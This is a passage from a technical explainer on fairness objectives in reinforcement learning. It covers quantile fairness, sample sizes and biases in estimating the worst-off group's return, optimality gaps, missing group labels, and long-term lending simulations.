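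Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches q = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many groups there are. The proof uses the centroid, or balance point, of the set of occupancies. Because group returns are linear, the policies that a group likes exactly as much as the centroid form a flat cut through the centroid. A theorem of Branko Grünbaum shows that such a cut leaves at least 1/e of the set's volume on each side.

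No higher figure is possible in general. Suppose there are three actions and three people, each of whom dislikes a different one. Someone must face their disliked action at least a third of the time, and only (2/3)² = 4/9 of policies are as bad or worse for them. With more actions and people, this share falls towards 1/e. (In the paper's own example each person likes one action, which gives 5/9 for three people, so the signs of the rewards have to be reversed.)

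Their algorithm turns each q into a minimum return for every group and finds the highest achievable q by bisection, as with the mean per visit. Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a simulation with five warehouses to monitor and ten people with different priorities. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone's rescaled return is equal, and got 0.06 for quantile fairness and 0.21 for the leximin rule. But the simulation gave people's rewards arbitrary scales, and leximin's result depends on those scales. A fairer comparison would have rescaled the rewards before applying leximin.

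That algorithm needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, so it can't be used with language models. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaces it with an algorithm that calls a standard training algorithm as a subroutine and does not depend directly on the number of states or actions. The paper proves the new algorithm correct and reports similar fairness with orders of magnitude less computation and data.

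Quantile fairness also has weaknesses. It ignores group size, as the maximin objective does, and it depends on how the designer describes the options. If the map listed district C as two identical streets, more of the possible timetables would spend a long time in C. The fairest policy would then raise C's share of the clinic's time from 33 to 53 per cent, although the district itself had not changed.

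For a language model, nearly all possible policies produce gibberish, so any working model scores higher than almost all of them for every group. A developer would need a more useful comparison set, such as all mixtures of the best model for each group. The centroid argument still guarantees that some mixture does at least as well for every group as a fraction 1/e of that set. If rewards cannot be negative, an equal mixture of the n groups' best models also gives each group at least 1/n of the most it could get, the same guarantee as Nash welfare.

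## Checking how the worst-off group fares

Every training method produces an estimate of the lowest group return, usually from the same episodes that the designer used to choose the policy. If the designer tried several policies and kept the best scorer, its score was probably partly due to luck in those episodes, so the estimate is likely to be too high. The designer should therefore hold the chosen policy fixed, run it in fresh episodes and estimate every group's return again.

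### How many episodes are enough

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. A group's reward per step, averaged over one episode, then also lies between 0 and 1. If X is the mean of this number over n independent episodes and μ is its true value, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|X − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The chance that at least one of |G| estimates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2|G| exp(−2nε²). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for n gives

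n = ln(2|G|/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 29,000 episodes for eight groups and about 53,000 for 1,024 groups. Every episode counts towards every group's estimate, so 128 times as many groups require less than twice as much data. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many episodes. An error of 0.01 is large for the clinic, where the best possible minimum is only 0.055 per step.

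Estimating the mean reward per visit takes far more episodes when the policy rarely visits a group. Suppose it visits a group's states in one episode in 100, and only once in each of those. Only the visits provide information about the mean, so collecting 29,000 visits takes about 2.9 million episodes. The group return is not as easy to estimate as it seems, because in episodes of 11 steps this group's reward per step is at most 1/1,100. An estimate that may be off by 0.01 therefore cannot distinguish good service from none.

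Other inequalities help only partly. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance, but its confidence intervals still widen as the smaller group's share of the data shrinks. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives bounds that hold for many groups at once. A simple version of these bounds was useful only for the largest groups, so the paper's method adjusts each bound to the group's size.

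The designer also has to decide what happens when the data are inconclusive. If a policy fails only when the data show that some group is below the guaranteed minimum, collecting little data on small groups makes the policy more likely to pass. Requiring every group's lower confidence limit to exceed the minimum reverses this incentive. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* builds fairness metrics from hypothesis tests and reports experiments in which these metrics encourage developers to gather more data.

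### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Even if each group's estimate is right on average, the lowest of them is not. Let g* be the group that is truly worst off. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for g*, so

E[ min_g V̂^g ] ≤ E[ V̂^{g*} ] = min_g V^g,

where V̂^g is the estimate of V^g. The bias is largest when many groups have similar returns, because noise then decides which one looks worst. Maximin policies often make returns equal, so they are especially prone to it.

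Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50, with a classifier that was right 80 per cent of the time for every group. The lowest measured group accuracy averaged about 65 per cent, although no group was worse off than any other. They also found that noise exaggerates the gap between the best and worst groups, and does so more when the same people are split into more groups.

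Standard error bars can be misleading when measuring how much performance varies between groups. In 1,000 simulations where all groups performed equally, none of the 95 per cent intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value. These intervals came from the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much a result varies. After a correction for the noise in both the data and the resampling, at least 93 per cent of the intervals contained it in every scenario.

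The designer can get a second figure by splitting the episodes in half, picking the worst-looking group in one half and estimating its return from the other. This figure is biased in the opposite direction, because the chosen group may not be the worst off. On average, the true minimum therefore lies between the two figures, though it may not in any one sample. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves the corresponding results for a maximum, where both biases are reversed. According to *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026), neither bias exceeds the expected value of the largest noise term.

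The identity of the worst-off group is even less reliable than its return. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, trained classifiers on American census data and compared pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of data. The worst-off combination of race and sex differed in 58 per cent of pairs. Before directing extra help to one group, a designer should check that that group comes out worst in several reruns.

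### How far the policy is from the best one

To check whether a better policy exists, the designer can compare a reliable estimate of the current policy's lowest return with the best reweighted return, the upper bound used earlier to stop fictitious play. The estimate alone does not show whether improvement is possible. This comparison works for any policy, however the designer found it.

Suppose the clinic spends 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of its time in A, B and C, and the districts get 0.55, 0.66 and 0.66. With weights of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, the bound is 0.60, so the 0.55 that district A gets is at most 0.05 below the maximin value. Other weights also give valid bounds, but these may be looser. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a bound of 0.66, which shows only that the policy is within 0.11 of the maximin value.

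The gap also shows what went wrong. Let V_λ(π) be the policy's reweighted return and m its lowest group return. Then

max_π′ V_λ(π′) − m = [ max_π′ V_λ(π′) − V_λ(π) ] + Σ_g λ_g (V^g(π) − m).

The term in square brackets is what the learner could gain by switching to a best response. The sum is what the regulator could gain by moving all the weight to the worst-off group. In the example, the bracketed term is zero because every timetable has a reweighted return of 0.6, and the sum is 5/11 × 0.11 = 0.05. More training on the same weights would therefore achieve nothing, and the clinic has to shift some time from B and C to A.

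Eaton and colleagues call a mixture and a set of weights a ν-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ν by switching. In the pure maximin problem, the gap is then at most 2ν.

The bound is guaranteed to hold only if the search finds the best reweighted return. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a learner that never discovers B and C would stay in A and get a reweighted return of 0.55. This equals the lowest group return of the policy being checked, so that policy would look optimal when it is not. Running several training algorithms on the same weights and keeping the highest result makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out.

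For a stricter check, the designer can use the dual that Park and colleagues derive. Any values v(s) that satisfy its inequalities give a valid upper bound, even if they are not optimal. If estimated values violate the inequalities by at most e, adding e to the bound for each step of the episode makes it valid again. This works when the designer can check every state and action, but for a neural network the largest violation is usually unknown.

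### Finding groups that cannot be helped

A group may have a low return because the policy neglects it or because no policy can do much for it. To tell these apart, the designer can compare the group's return with V*_g, the highest return that a policy trained for that group alone could achieve. In the clinic, V*_g is 1.1 for A, 2.2 for B and 3.3 for C.

If V*_g is zero and rewards cannot be negative, the designer should remove the group from the objective, as with empty groups, and report it separately, because its members need a different kind of help.

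Comparing each return with V*_g also shows when a group absorbs most of the resources for little benefit, which equal returns alone would not reveal. When a step in A yields only 0.01, the maximin policy gives every district a return of about 0.10. That is 92 per cent of A's maximum, but only 5 per cent of B's and 3 per cent of C's.

Work on prediction uses the same comparison. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) subtracts the lowest error any model could achieve for a group from that group's error, so that a group that is inherently hard to predict does not dominate the objective. This minimum is usually unknown, so the method estimates it with a separate optimisation for each group. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) makes a similar adjustment to avoid favouring groups only because their data are noisy.

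Training a policy for group g alone can underestimate V*_g, because the algorithm may miss a better policy. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that no policy can help the group, especially if the training data contain few examples of serving it. If there are too many groups to test, the designer can test the one the optimiser identifies as worst off and those with the largest weights.

The weights show which groups limit the lowest return. At an exact solution, the gap in the last formula is zero, so every group with a positive weight must have the lowest return. If a group has a large weight but a return well above the lowest, this suggests that the weights and the policy do not match. A group with zero weight may still be among the worst off. For example, if two groups contain the same states, the solver may put all the weight on one of them, although both are equally badly off.

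### What the other groups lose

A single policy gives decision makers little idea of how much return they would give up to help the worst-off group. A designer can show this by solving the problem for several guaranteed minimum returns and reporting each group's return and the total, as Eaton and colleagues do for their network. The results for the clinic are as follows.

| Guaranteed minimum | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Total |
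|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Each increase of 0.2 lowers total reward by 0.5, but it lowers C's reward by 0.9. The gains of A and B offset almost half of C's loss, so a report that gave only the total would understate how much C loses.

Here, total reward falls in a straight line as the minimum rises. In general, the line can bend downwards but never upwards. Blending two policies equally gives at least the average of their minimums and exactly the average of their totals, so each further increase of the same size in the minimum reduces the total by at least as much as the last. A steep slope also indicates that a group is hard to help. If a step in A yielded 0.01, raising the minimum by 0.01 would reduce total reward by 0.295 instead of 0.025.

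*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) applies a "no-harm" criterion, which requires that no group have a higher error than it would with a baseline model. This is sensible when better training can help one group without harming another. For the clinic, the criterion can rule out any help for A or B, as in the earlier example where the baseline stayed in C. The comparison with a baseline is still worth reporting, because people in C should know what they are giving up.

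Checking the worst-off group can also reveal that everyone has lost. Tomar tested a method that sets separate decision thresholds for each group to make their error rates equal. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. A policy that exactly maximises the lowest group return can't reduce that return, but a badly trained one can. The designer should therefore compare the trained policy's lowest group return with that of a policy trained only for total reward.

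Evaluators also need to compare differences between policies with differences between reruns. When a method in Tomar's tests narrowed a gap by race or sex, at least one measure for groups defined by both got worse in 70 per cent of cases. The figure was 55 per cent even for ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

### Missing and wrong labels

All these checks require knowing who belongs to which group. According to *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, research on fairness in this field commonly assumes that the system can observe group membership, and leaving this information out does little to make decisions fair. But the law may restrict collecting such data, and people may not want to share it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that only 14 per cent of teenage users of Meta's services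 share complete profiles.

Designers often guess missing group labels from other information, such as a person's neighbourhood. Random mistakes in these guesses make the groups look more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size have average returns of 0.2 and 0.8 per member, and one person in five in each group has the wrong label. The measured averages are then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.68, so the worst-off group appears 60 per cent better off than it is. This can offset the downward bias of the minimum, but the two errors need not be the same size.

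Mistakes about group membership that depend on the outcome can have the opposite effect and make a group look worse off than it is. If half of a group lives in a poor district and gets a reward of 0.2 each, and the other half lives in a rich district and gets 0.6, the group's average is 0.4. Guessing membership from district may count only the poor half, which gives an average of 0.2. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the bias that inaccurate membership probabilities cause in various fairness measures, and gives designers a way to estimate a plausible range for it.

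Missing labels seem to matter more in evaluation than in training. When Tomar hid some or all labels from the training methods but kept them all for evaluation, the recommended method changed in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rerunning the whole audit with complete labels changed it in 54 per cent. The reruns also changed the sample of data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they still suggest that a designer with a limited labelling budget should first label the people in the evaluation data.

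People whose group label is missing can be treated as a separate group, though it may be too small for precise estimates. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates fairness tools for early-warning systems on test data that included 42 people of unknown gender. One tool's predictions identified 67 per cent of the true cases among them, with a 95 per cent interval from 44 to 88 per cent. The study also found that two of the tools select the smallest group for help, on the assumption that it is the most deprived. Such a tool can correct the wrong group even when every label is right.

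### Groups that nobody listed

Some training methods try to help the worst-off group without knowing the groups, typically by finding people whom the model serves badly and giving them more weight. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where a group might be water birds photographed on land. The evidence is less encouraging than descriptions of the methods suggest. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes four well-known methods, JTT, CnC, EIIL and DFR, as using group labels for validation, the stage at which developers choose settings. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need group labels.

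*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) presents a method that uses no group labels. It beat most other methods without group labels on several datasets, though the paper notes that methods with group information typically do better. On one popular dataset, several published results exceeded a reference score, which the paper describes as a possible sign that researchers have tuned their methods to the benchmark.

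Wang and colleagues point out that the people a model serves worst may be outliers or hard cases with nothing else in common, so helping them may do little for a disadvantaged community.

The same idea is more useful as a check. The designer can compute the average expected return of the tenth of the population with the lowest expected returns. No group that makes up at least a tenth of the population can have a lower average, whether or not the designer listed it. In the earlier division of one unit between people only in A and people only in B, this average is zero because half the population received nothing.

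To check how the worst-off group fares, we need each person's expected return, which we can estimate by averaging their returns over repeated episodes in a simulator. In a single real episode, the tenth of people with the lowest returns will include many who were just unlucky, so their average return will make the policy look worse for the worst-off group than it is.

### When the gap closes but people's lives diverge

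A policy can pass every check within an episode and still make a group worse off later. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this by simulating a lender and 24,000 people, half men and half women, with the men starting out wealthier. Borrowers who repay gain wealth, and people apply for loans more often if their group is wealthier or has had more approvals.

In one version, the objective included a penalty for approving creditworthy men and women at different rates. The gap in overall approval rates fell to 0.01, but approval rates alone missed large differences in loans and wealth. Men applied about four times as often as women and received 318 loans per person, compared with 80 for women. The gap in average wealth reached 1,087, close to the 1,181 under a lender that maximised only profit. By the end, under 2 per cent of women received a loan in each episode.

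Another version rewarded the lender for both profit and the poorer group's wealth. The lender favoured women, even after they had become wealthier than men. Women received 790 loans per person and men 80, and the wealth gap reached 3,082 in women's favour. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the maximin criterion, which ignores changes in the better-off group's wealth. That explanation seems incomplete. Once men were poorer, the criterion rewarded raising their wealth, so a lender that optimised it well would have switched to favouring them. Poor training is a more likely cause, and regular checks on which group is worst off would have caught the problem.

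Optimising only for the present can also defeat the objective. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) simulated two groups whose members become more or less qualified in response to a classifier's decisions. One classifier minimised the larger of the two groups' current losses, plus a penalty for unequal acceptance rates. Its measured disparity never rose above about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the groups' qualification rates drifted apart. Reinforcement learning agents that planned ahead brought both groups to high qualification rates and had lower losses over the whole episode.

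In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) show the more hopeful result that, in a simple model of repeated selection, policies that invest in people can remove long-term disparities with little loss to the decision maker. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes tracking both the fairness of current decisions and how much each group's qualifications are expected to improve.

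The simplest precaution for a designer is to run the simulation well beyond the training horizon without resetting people's circumstances, and to record who stops applying as well as what applicants receive. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts people's responses. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real populations could truly validate such methods, and that deploying them may be ethically fraught.
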